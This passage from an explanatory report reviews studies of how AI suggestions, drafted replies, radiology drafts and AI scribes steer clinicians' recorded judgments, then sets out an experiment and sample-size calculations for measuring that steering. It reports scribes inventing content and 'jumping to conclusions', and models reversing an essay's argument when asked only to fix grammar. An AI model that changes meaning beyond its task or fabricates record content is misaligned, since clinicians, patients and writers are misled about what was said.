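The program did not necessarily mislead the pathologists in all 93 of those readings (77.5%), because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Perhaps those cases were hard for both people and software. In the other 12, the program's error replaced a correct unaided diagnosis. The pathologists could have been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so when they had the right answer and the program had a wrong one, they followed the program at least 31% of the time.

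In almost all of the other 20 losses the program was right, and none came from adopting a wrong prediction. They are a reminder that experts sometimes change their minds between two readings for no obvious reason.

The rate at which a tool causes new errors is the product of three rates: how often its advice is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right without it in those cases, and how often she then follows the wrong advice. In an invented example, a doctor would have been right alone in half the cases that her tool gets wrong, and she follows the tool in 30% of those. If the tool is wrong for 2% of patients, it causes 3 new errors per 1,000 patients. If it is wrong for 20%, it causes 30, even though the doctor follows wrong advice at the same rate.

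A buyer has to weigh these errors against the mistakes that correct advice prevents. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, an accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. As a rough estimate, a tool that behaved like the first for most patients and like the second for the rest would do more harm than good if it was biased for more than about one patient in five. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious, but a needless blood test does far less harm than sending home a man who is having a heart attack.

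The three factors can also affect one another. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people followed the wrong labels more often as the session went on, perhaps because they were tired or had come to trust a program that was usually right. If the same happens in clinical work, a more accurate tool will make fewer errors, but clinicians will be more likely to accept each one. Van den Berge and colleagues found no such effect in their five-minute experiment with residents.

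A buyer also can't assume that a program's error rate will stay the same wherever it is used. Guo and colleagues' program was nearly always right on the four tasks in the trial with pathologists. On another task, predicting from a lung tumour whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. The trial took place at the hospital where the program's developers had gathered some of their data, so the program may make more mistakes elsewhere. Mistakes can also be concentrated in one group, so a program that is wrong for 2% of patients overall could be wrong for most of those over 80.

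Guo and colleagues found that AI made the eight pathologists agree with each other much more often, especially on tissue they had to diagnose during an operation. Most of this agreement was on the right diagnosis. But two pathologists who have read the same AI prediction no longer give independent opinions, so a hospital that relies on a second reader may catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Some clinicians do worse because they trust AI too little. The junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from using it, compared with 4.4 for the senior ones, partly because the juniors had more errors to correct. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the experts who relied less on AI avoided some bad advice but may also have ignored good advice. In another trial that Bokov and colleagues cite, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself.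 Making clinicians suspicious of every suggestion would therefore also lead to wrong diagnoses.

### From a panel to the cursor

None of these experiments tested inline suggestions. Participants read a chat, rating, label or number that they knew came from an AI, then entered their own answer separately. Inline suggestions could plausibly influence clinicians more or less than this kind of advice.

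An inline suggestion might influence clinicians more than a chatbot's advice because it also reaches those who would never have asked, such as the roughly three in ten doctors in Pakistan who did not use ChatGPT. The doctors in Pakistan also had to set out evidence for and against their diagnoses, which might have shown them that something was wrong, whereas pressing Tab to accept a suggestion doesn't require this. The suggestion also comes without an explanation, though judging by the American trial, that may make little difference.

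On the other hand, an inline suggestion such as "musculoskeletal" comes without reasons. A chatbot can give several plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and doctors seem more likely to agree with advice that includes reasons. Autocomplete's lack of authority may also protect clinicians, since in two of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who found the AI more helpful tended to make more errors.

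The timing of advice also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study of a voice-based system that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. Inline text suggestions usually come later than this. The researchers conclude that the value of diagnostic AI may depend on how its output fits into a doctor's reasoning as well as on the quality of the model.

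The chatbot in Pakistan and the programs in the pathology trials also generated their advice without the doctor's opinion as input, whereas an inline model may suggest text that agrees with what she has already typed. If she is wrongly leaning towards a muscle strain, the model may repeat her mistake. This would cause fewer new errors than the trials suggest, because she was going to be wrong anyway. It would also prevent fewer errors, since a tool that agrees with her can't supply the kind of correction that made the lung pathologists more accurate.

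## What happens when AI drafts the professional's own text

When a clinician opens a reply, report or note drafted by AI, it already contains an answer, so reading the AI's opinion and recording their own are no longer separate steps.

None of the studies in this section showed practising professionals inline suggestions and then measured the conclusions they recorded. Even the evaluation at the Freiburg eye clinic did not compare diagnoses. The closest available evidence comes from studies of drafted text. A draft could steer clinicians more than inline suggestions do, because they have to act to remove a mistake, or less, because they know that checking the draft is their task.

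### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients now send questions to their doctors through hospital websites, and some record systems draft the answers. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested such drafts on six doctors who treat cancer with radiation. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 100 messages from cancer patients, had an oncologist edit them for realism, and then had GPT-4 draft replies. Each doctor answered 26 messages by hand, then edited the drafts for the same messages until they were fit to send.

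The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The edited replies differed significantly in content from the same doctors' own replies, but not from the drafts. The doctors also agreed with each other more when editing drafts. Their agreement score rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

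Some of that is only extra length, since a doctor who writes 34 words leaves out plenty of advice she would happily endorse. The omissions are more worrying, because the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to describe what the doctor would do next. They were more likely to explain, to recommend self-care and to say what to do if things got worse. If a patient writes that she has become breathless, a kind paragraph about resting could keep her at home when "come in today" would have brought her to the clinic.

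Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. The doctors always replied by hand first, and none answered the same message by hand twice, so we don't know how much a doctor's answers vary between attempts. But random variation would not make the answers resemble the drafts. The instructions may explain more of the effect, because the doctors had to make each draft acceptable, which is easier than making it say what they would have said.

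*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine surgeons at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer by hand, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third revised a draft by giving the model instructions. The surgeons who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One of them held a draft to an easier standard than his own advice. He tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

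That is steering by the definition used here, because the advice the surgeon signed changed and the patient will follow it, even though his private view stayed the same. People writing about social media accepted suggestions for much the same reason. Another surgeon thought the drafts had a deeper effect, saying, "It changes our mindset."

Answers took 52 seconds to write from scratch and 28 seconds with an editable draft. Nearly all of the time saved came from drafts that nobody changed, since edited drafts took 50 seconds each. The unchanged drafts must have taken about 21 seconds on average, enough time to read some 60 words once and think briefly. A hospital that persuaded its doctors to edit most drafts would therefore lose much of the time it hoped to save.

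The drafts improved the answers on average. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They judged 14 of the answers written without a draft harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. The surgeons using the drafts also caught some plain errors, such as a claim that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. But colleagues who rate an answer as acceptable can't tell whether the surgeon who signed it would have given different advice without the draft.

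The doctors in Chen and colleagues' study thought that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments, and death in one, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. Neither study planted errors in the drafts, so neither shows how often doctors send a draft that contains a known mistake.

In practice, clinicians ignore many drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts available to them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. They wrote faster but took longer to read before acting, and saved no time overall.

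The 86% may overstate how much drafts steer clinicians, who probably start from the drafts they already agree with. They may also keep a draft's wording but change its medical content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. The study's examples showed doctors keeping the drafts' pleasantries but making substantive edits. A count of shared words doesn't show whether a doctor rewrote one crucial sentence or deleted a greeting.

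### Drafted radiology reports

Radiologists were editing prepared text long before AI could draft reports. Many start from a template that describes a normal scan, with lines such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), and change whatever doesn't fit. An experiment that compares AI drafts with usual practice therefore compares two kinds of prepared text. A template could also steer a radiologist if she leaves in a normal finding that she hasn't checked.

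In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one qualified radiologist and two in training report on 20 chest CT scans, each using the normal template for half the scans and a draft for the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 build the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, then insert one to three errors in half of them. The median time to finish a report was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 with templates. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that was not statistically significant.

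Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 with templates. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained at least one planted error, so the readers must have removed many of them, unless most were trivial. The researchers did not report how many planted errors survived. Prevented omissions could also offset some surviving errors in the totals, because the rest of each draft came from a radiologist's finished report and could remind the reader of a real abnormality she would have missed. A draft that prevented four such omissions and introduced three false findings would appear slightly better than the template. With three readers, the study couldn't have detected a moderate rise in errors. Several of its authors work for a company that sells radiology AI.

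The largest study took place during actual patient care at an American hospital system. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists had written from AI drafts with the same number written before the drafts became available. Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period. Peers who reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

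These radiologists edited far more than the eye surgeons. The median draft needed about three word changes for every ten words for chest X-rays, and about six for other X-rays. The radiologists could check each draft against the image, which makes false statements easier to catch, just as a heart tracing lets a doctor check the printed reading above it. Choosing whether to use a draft also helps. The study did not randomise anyone, and radiologists may have kept the drafts for easier images.

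Peer reviewers are better at finding mistakes than at noticing when an AI draft has influenced a radiologist's judgment. The reviewers all agreed on the accuracy score for only 61% of reports, so a radiologist who left out a borderline finding because the draft didn't mention it might well have received the top score.

This model was also weakest on borderline findings. While testing it as an alarm for collapsed lungs, Huang and colleagues identified 33 cases that needed urgent attention. The model missed nine, and in eight of those the radiologist had called the collapse small, suspected or uncertain, while the model reported no significant collapse. The researchers treated the radiologists' final reports as correct. If a radiologist had started from one of the model's drafts and left that error in, the final report would have agreed with the model and the miss would not have been counted.

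AI drafts can help less experienced radiologists. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images, one editing an AI draft and the other writing without one. The edited drafts scored 4.36 for quality on average and the other reports 4.12, a difference of a little over a third of the typical spread between reports. A senior radiologist checked every report before the hospital issued it.

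*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which AI-drafted chest reports cut reading time from 34.2 seconds to 19.8 and helped radiologists detect several abnormalities, though one of the study's authors worked for the developer. The review also covers 18,680 chest X-rays that radiologists read with the help of an AI. They read faster only when the AI had found nothing, taking 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. When it had found something, they took as long as before. This is sensible if the program is accurate, but it means that radiologists spent the least time on the images where an omission by the software would do the most damage.

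### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note from it. The doctor has usually reached a view before she reads the draft. This may protect her diagnosis, since the general practitioners who saw a list of diseases late rarely changed their answers. But if she reviews the note at the end of the day, after 20 other patients, she may no longer remember what she thought about the ten o'clock patient's chest pain and may rely on the note instead.

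AI scribes make frequent mistakes, although there is no single error rate. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. The auditors verified an error in 24.8% of the notes, excluding invented names and dates, which a connection to the patient's record would have prevented. The share of sampled notes with a verified error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the auditors applied. In one consultation, the doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the scribes recorded it as given.

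An error like that matters for diagnosis because doctors think aloud. The emergency doctor might tell her patient that it's probably his ribs, to calm him while she waits for the blood test. If the scribe writes "musculoskeletal chest pain" under "assessment", his next doctor will read her reassurance as a conclusion.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff surveyed reported that the scribe software had made things up, and 16% reported bias, including a tendency towards particular diagnoses. One doctor wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Another said it emphasised the more minor problems discussed.

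Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists who had just used an AI scribe with actors playing patients. One had asked a patient whether she could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that she "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the translation, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that such wording can imply a formal assessment that nobody made. The scribe had also described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. Bokhari and colleagues raise the concern that a scribe's summary may sway the psychiatrist's reasoning, but the interviews were not designed to show whether it does.

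The scribe's template could also influence the psychiatrist in a useful way. It marked topics the psychiatrist had not covered, such as the patient's history with the police and courts, and one participant thought this would help in real practice. Marking a topic "not assessed" may be the safest suggestion a scribe can make, since it prompts a question without supplying the answer.

Doctors differ greatly in how much they correct. Among 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% found errors in between 10% and 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, 16% corrected a tenth or less. Correction works well for some kinds of mistake. *For the record*, a review of the field, cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions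 may be especially hard to catch. A doctor can see that a misheard drug name looks wrong, but if a note leaves out that a patient's chest pain eased when he sat down, nothing on the page shows that the detail is missing.

To find out whether AI scribes change the diagnoses or billing codes that doctors sign, researchers need to compare similar visits with and without a scribe. Surveys and error counts can't show this. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, few researchers have even compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed.

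### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

One large randomised trial looked for signs of steering in routine care and found none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that questions patients on a phone before they see a specialist. The chatbot then writes a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against. The researchers randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields.

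The specialists looked at each report for about 15 seconds before meeting the patient. They saw only age and sex for patients in the control group. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for the control group.

Tao and colleagues tested whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments by collecting 876 of the doctors' notes, 576 on patients who had used the chatbot and 300 on patients who had not. They trained a program on two thirds of the notes to tell the two kinds apart and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 combines the share of notes labelled "chatbot" that were labelled correctly with the share of chatbot notes that the program identified.

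Tossing a coin for each note would have done as well. About two thirds of the notes came from chatbot patients. If the test notes had the same mix, coin tosses would identify half of the chatbot notes, and about two thirds of the "chatbot" labels would be correct, giving an F1 of 0.57. Separate comparisons of the history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences.

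Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. The result does make a large, uniform effect unlikely. If the reports had led doctors to order many more tests, or to write in the chatbot's style, the comparisons would probably have detected it. But doctors had no easy way to copy the text, because the researchers deliberately showed it only on the patient's phone. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when the text is already in the note or one keypress away.

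The program also had to find a pattern shared by many notes, and steering may not produce one. Suppose the chatbot led doctors to change ten diagnoses from asthma to bronchitis and ten others from bronchitis to asthma. Twenty patients would have a different diagnosis, but both groups of notes would contain the same mix of diseases. Changes in one note in fifty would be just as hard to detect, even if all of them were mistakes. The separate comparison of diagnoses wouldn't help, because it used only the number of diagnoses in each note, and writing "heart failure" instead of "asthma" doesn't change that number.

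The chatbot's diagnoses substantially agreed with the doctors' notes in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in a few per cent. In most of the rest, the doctor had recorded no diagnosis, which further weakened the test. The agreement also does not show that the doctors followed the chatbot.

The trial randomised patients, not doctors, so the same specialists could see patients from all three groups. If a specialist had picked up a habit from the chatbot's reports, such as considering a disease she used to overlook, she would probably have applied it to control patients too, making the two sets of notes look alike. The volunteers who judged coloured cells carried over an AI's errors in a similar way.

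The doctors' ratings seem at odds with the null result. Of the 111 doctors, 72 rated the chatbot useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as a feature they valued. They may have meant that the suggestions confirmed what they already thought, or helped them reach the same conclusion faster. But a suggestion that is useful for a decision will sometimes change it, and the notes were a poor place to look for such changes.

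### Peer reviewers and their scores

Scientists who review each other's papers also write a text and record a judgment, in this case a score. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had found that AI had generated or heavily edited 21% of them. These reviews scored papers a full point higher on average, on a scale that goes up to 10. They also put less weight on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale.

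One point on a review score matters a lot when a conference accepts only some of its papers, and the reviewers were machine-learning researchers, who should know the weaknesses of language models better than most doctors do. But the reviewers weren't assigned to use AI, and those who let a model write their reviews may be more hurried or more lenient than their colleagues, and would perhaps have given higher scores anyway. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same paper would remove differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Software that detects AI text can also mislabel a review.

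The 21% combines two different situations. One reviewer may have read the paper, settled on a score and asked a model to improve her English. Another may have uploaded the paper and pasted in whatever came back. The second reviewer's score might be the model's, in which case it shows how the model rated the paper, not how a suggestion changes a person's judgment.

Medical studies also need to distinguish the quality of AI drafts from their effect on the professionals who use them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a comparison of chest X-ray reports in which readers accepted 70.5% of those written entirely by AI and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. This measures how good the drafts are, but not what a radiologist does with a bad one, which depends on whether she reads it, notices the mistake and thinks it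 worth correcting.

In an experiment with ordinary writers, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. They separated those who relied heavily on it from the 28 who used it for little or none of their text. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with no firm opinion may have left more of the writing to it.

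A model can change a writer's conclusion even when asked only to correct grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked for different kinds of revision. The models changed the meaning even in the grammar-only condition. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. One model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, removed the "perhaps", and wrote that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A reviewer or doctor who had asked only for a grammar check would have little reason to look for a reversed argument.

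## How to test whether a tool is steering its users

A hospital or software supplier can run the missing experiment on its own tool by comparing the judgments professionals record with and without inline suggestions. The test requires written cases with known answers and a copy of the tool in which testers can choose which suggestions appear. The smallest version worked out below also requires 66 users for about 45 minutes each. The procedure comes mostly from experiments on clinicians who used other kinds of AI advice, and the formulas come from guides to medical and educational research.

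### Setting up the test

The first step is to list the fields where users record judgments, such as the assessment, plan and discharge decision in an emergency note, or the score in a peer review. Fields that look clerical can matter too. Doctors tested less for lung clots when the triage nurse's "reason for visit" named heart failure. The next step is to define what would count as a different judgment in each field. Replacing "possible angina" with "musculoskeletal pain" obviously would, but so might dropping "possible", or setting a review in three months instead of one week. The test should then have one field and one measure as its main result, because a test with ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one of them by luck.

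The next step is to choose cases with agreed answers. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) offers a good example of how to do this. In this trial, 228 critical care doctors chose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers based six cases on real patients. Before recruiting anyone, they had five specialists score every treatment a participant could choose, from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The specialists did not see the AI's output, so it couldn't influence the answer key. In each case, between one and four of the 14 to 16 treatments got the top score, which is more realistic than requiring a single right answer.

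Trying the cases on a few colleagues who don't have the tool is useful because the test can't detect harm on cases that nearly everyone gets wrong alone, or a benefit on cases that nearly everyone gets right.

Each case needs one right suggestion and one plausible wrong one. The best source of wrong suggestions is the tool itself. Testers can run it on the cases, or on similar old records, and keep its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues used a working cell detector in their pathology experiment to see how experts respond to realistic errors. Errors that testers invent may be too easy to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes automated checks on a model that answers questions from databases. The checks blocked at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself.

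Those checks were software, but people also catch large errors more easily. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts rated teaching videos and also saw an AI's ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. A test made up mostly of large errors would therefore make a tool look safer than it is.

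Some of the wrong suggestions should be omissions, such as a plan that leaves out the second blood test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and all seven were omissions. Human readers may miss omissions too.

A live model adapts its suggestions to what the user has typed, which complicates the test. A doctor who has written "worried about his heart" would rarely see "musculoskeletal" next, so showing it to her would tell us little about the real tool. Testers can avoid this by supplying the opening words themselves, such as "chest pain, likely", and showing the suggestion before she types anything that reveals her own view.

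One randomly chosen group of users works through the cases with no suggestions, and another gets inline suggestions. Each user in the second group sees the right suggestion on some cases and the wrong one on others, chosen at random for each user. Everyone in this group should get some right suggestions, because users who saw only wrong ones would soon stop reading them. Comparing right with wrong suggestions also separates the effect of the content from the distraction of having any grey text on the screen.

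The people who judge cases without the tool should be different from those who use it, because users may carry the tool's mistakes over into cases they judge unaided. Sivaraman and colleagues instead had each doctor judge one randomly chosen case unaided, which needs fewer people but risks this carryover.

A third group sees the same words as static text beside the case, as one group did in the 2026 experiments on opinions. If this group makes as many errors as the inline group, the content is probably causing the steering, and moving it away from the cursor would not help much. If the inline group makes more errors, the way the text appears matters too. The static text should appear when the inline suggestion would and stay as long, or the comparison will partly measure how much time people had to read.

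Finally, testers can ask for a user's private view on a separate screen, once she has finished a note and can no longer change it. They can ask how likely she thinks each of three or four diagnoses is, from 0 to 100%, and what she would do next. A doctor who recorded "musculoskeletal" but puts the chance of a heart attack at 30% has kept her own view. Because the question prompts people to weigh alternatives, testers should ask it only after a user's last case and randomize the order of cases between users. That gives one response per person, which is enough for a rough picture.

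### What to count

The main result is the share of recorded judgments that are correct in each condition. The acceptance rate is a poor substitute, although *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that research on advice has typically measured reliance that way.

Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, 90 of them right. One doctor accepts 80 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Another accepts 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the suggestions, but the second doctor accepts wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the similar point that people can do well by complying with an accurate system even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

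Measuring acceptance also misses partial influence. In the sepsis trial, doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose something one step away from it, often keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. An acceptance log would record these adjusted plans as rejections, yet many were better than the recommendation. Doctors in this group chose a top-scoring treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Unaided doctors did so 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from 56.3%.

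Users' confidence is no better a measure. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts rated their confidence at 3.30 out of 5 working alone and 3.64 with the AI. Their estimates had also improved on average, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but a confidence score can't show which answers got worse. Users' opinions of a suggestion may also be a poor guide to what they record. The experts who rated teaching videos agreed much less with the planted errors than with correct AI ratings, but they revised their own ratings about equally often after both, in 21% and 17% of cases.

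Both kinds of error matter, since a user can follow bad advice or refuse good advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates four outcomes:

- The user was right alone, the advice is wrong, and she keeps her answer.
- The user was right alone, the advice is wrong, and she changes her answer. This is over-reliance.
- The user was wrong alone, the advice is right, and she changes her answer.
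- The user was wrong alone, the advice is right, and she keeps her answer. This is under-reliance.

A test that counted only over-reliance would give its best score to a tool that everybody ignores.

To identify which answers change when the tool is used, each user has to judge the same cases twice, first alone and then with the tool, as Rosbach and colleagues' participants did two weeks apart. Another group should judge the cases twice without the tool, to show how often people change their minds anyway. Comparing one group that uses the tool with another that doesn't avoids the second session but shows only the net change. If accuracy is 75% without the tool and 55% with it, the tool could have misled 20 users in every 100, or misled 25 and corrected 5 others.

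When the judgment is a number, testers who have a first answer can also measure how far each user moved. The usual formula, which Rosbach and colleagues discuss, is called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggested answer − first answer)

A peer reviewer who would give a paper 4, sees a suggested score of 7 and records 5 has given the suggestion a weight of one third, because she moved one of the three points between her first score and the suggested one. The weight is undefined when the two scores are equal, because the formula then divides by zero. A high weight is good or bad depending on whether the suggestion was right.

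### A worked example

The accuracy figures in this example are invented. Doctors working alone record the right diagnosis for 75% of cases. With a right suggestion they manage 85%, and with a wrong one 55%. If 90% of the tool's suggestions are right, overall accuracy is:

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%

For every 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

| | Patients | Right diagnoses without the tool | Right diagnoses with the tool | Difference |
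|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | 900 | 675 | 765 | +90 |
| Suggestion is wrong | 100 | 75 | 55 | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 820 | +70 |

The tool has steered doctors to the wrong diagnosis in at least 20 cases that they would otherwise have got right. Most buyers would be pleased with the average gain of seven percentage points, which doesn't show these errors.

The tool would still do more harm than good if the new errors were, on average, more than four and a half times as serious as the ones it prevented.

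The tool breaks even when overall accuracy equals the 75% that doctors achieve alone. If p is the share of suggestions that are right:

85p + 55(1 − p) = 75, so p = 20/30, or two thirds

Wrong suggestions lower these doctors' accuracy by 20 points and right ones raise it by 10, so the tool must make at least two right suggestions for every wrong one to avoid lowering their accuracy overall. A tool that is right 60% of the time would leave them less accurate than they would be without it.

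The example assumes that doctors working alone do equally well on the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In practice, a tool may fail mostly on cases that doctors also find hard, as the lung pathology program did, and then it causes fewer new errors. The testers also decide how many wrong suggestions to show, so the experiment can't supply the 90%, and average accuracy across the test cases doesn't estimate the tool's effect in use. They have to estimate the tool's error rate separately, by running it on a long, unselected series of ordinary records.

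### How many people the test needs

The test must include enough readings, meaning judgments of one case by one person, to detect a fall from 75% to 55%. Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for comparing two proportions:

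readings per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.55, the result is 7.84 × 0.435 / 0.04, or 85.3, which rounds up to 86 readings per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, gives 89.

Either number would be enough only if every reading came from a different person. Readings from the same person resemble each other, because a cautious doctor tends to be cautious about every patient, so six readings from one doctor contain less information than one reading from each of six doctors. Testers allow for this by multiplying the number of readings by the design effect:

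design effect = 1 + (readings per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation ranges from 0, if a person's readings are no more alike than readings from different people, to 1, if they are identical. With six readings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, so each group needs about 128 readings, or 22 people.

Researchers have to guess the correlation before they run the test. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* says that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but Sivaraman and colleagues planned for values up to 0.4. At 0.4, the test needs 43 people instead of 22. The formula also doesn't account for the similarity between readings of the same case, so using many different cases is better than showing everyone the same six.

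Detecting a smaller effect takes a much larger test. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter and warn that published effects tend to be exaggerated. The table assumes six readings per person with a correlation of 0.1.

| Comparison | Readings per group before correction | Readings per group after correction | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (75%) against a wrong suggestion (55%) | 86 | about 128 | 22 |
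| Alone (75%) against a wrong suggestion (65%) | 326 | about 489 | 82 |
| Wrong inline suggestion (55%) against the same words as static text (65%) | 373 | about 559 | 94 |

A test with three groups of 22 could therefore detect a large fall in accuracy caused by a tool, but it would probably miss a ten-point difference between inline and static text. A hospital with few doctors might leave out the static group or run the test jointly with other hospitals that use the same tool.

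Each user in the inline group needs to see six wrong suggestions, which takes 24 cases if a quarter of all suggestions are wrong. Doctors in the sepsis trial took a median of 106 seconds per case, so 24 cases would take about 42 minutes. Even with 18 right suggestions per user, detecting the rise from 75% to 85% would take 38 people per group. A test just large enough to detect the harm can easily miss the benefit, and testers could then wrongly conclude that the tool does no good.

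### Checks after release

Users in a test know they are being studied, and they use the tool for less than an hour. Its effect may change over months of ordinary work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Four checks are practical, though each can give misleading results.

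The most informative test is to withhold suggestions at random, for example in one note in ten, while still recording what the tool would have suggested. Suppose the doctor's diagnosis matches the tool's first suggestion in 80% of notes where the doctor could see it and 70% of notes where it was hidden. Then the suggestions changed the diagnosis in at least 10% of the notes where they appeared. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know the right diagnosis, but it can't show whether the changes were improvements. To find that out, reviewers who don't know which notes had suggestions must judge a sample, using later test results and return visits.

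Randomly withholding a tool's suggestions gives the wrong estimate of its effect if the tool has changed how doctors work without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision-support software and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. In an invented example, doctors who have never had the tool are right 75% of the time. After six months with it, they are right 80% of the time when they see a suggestion and 71% when the software withholds it. The tool appears to add nine points, but the gain over never having had it is only five. The other four points are accuracy the doctors have lost when working without it.

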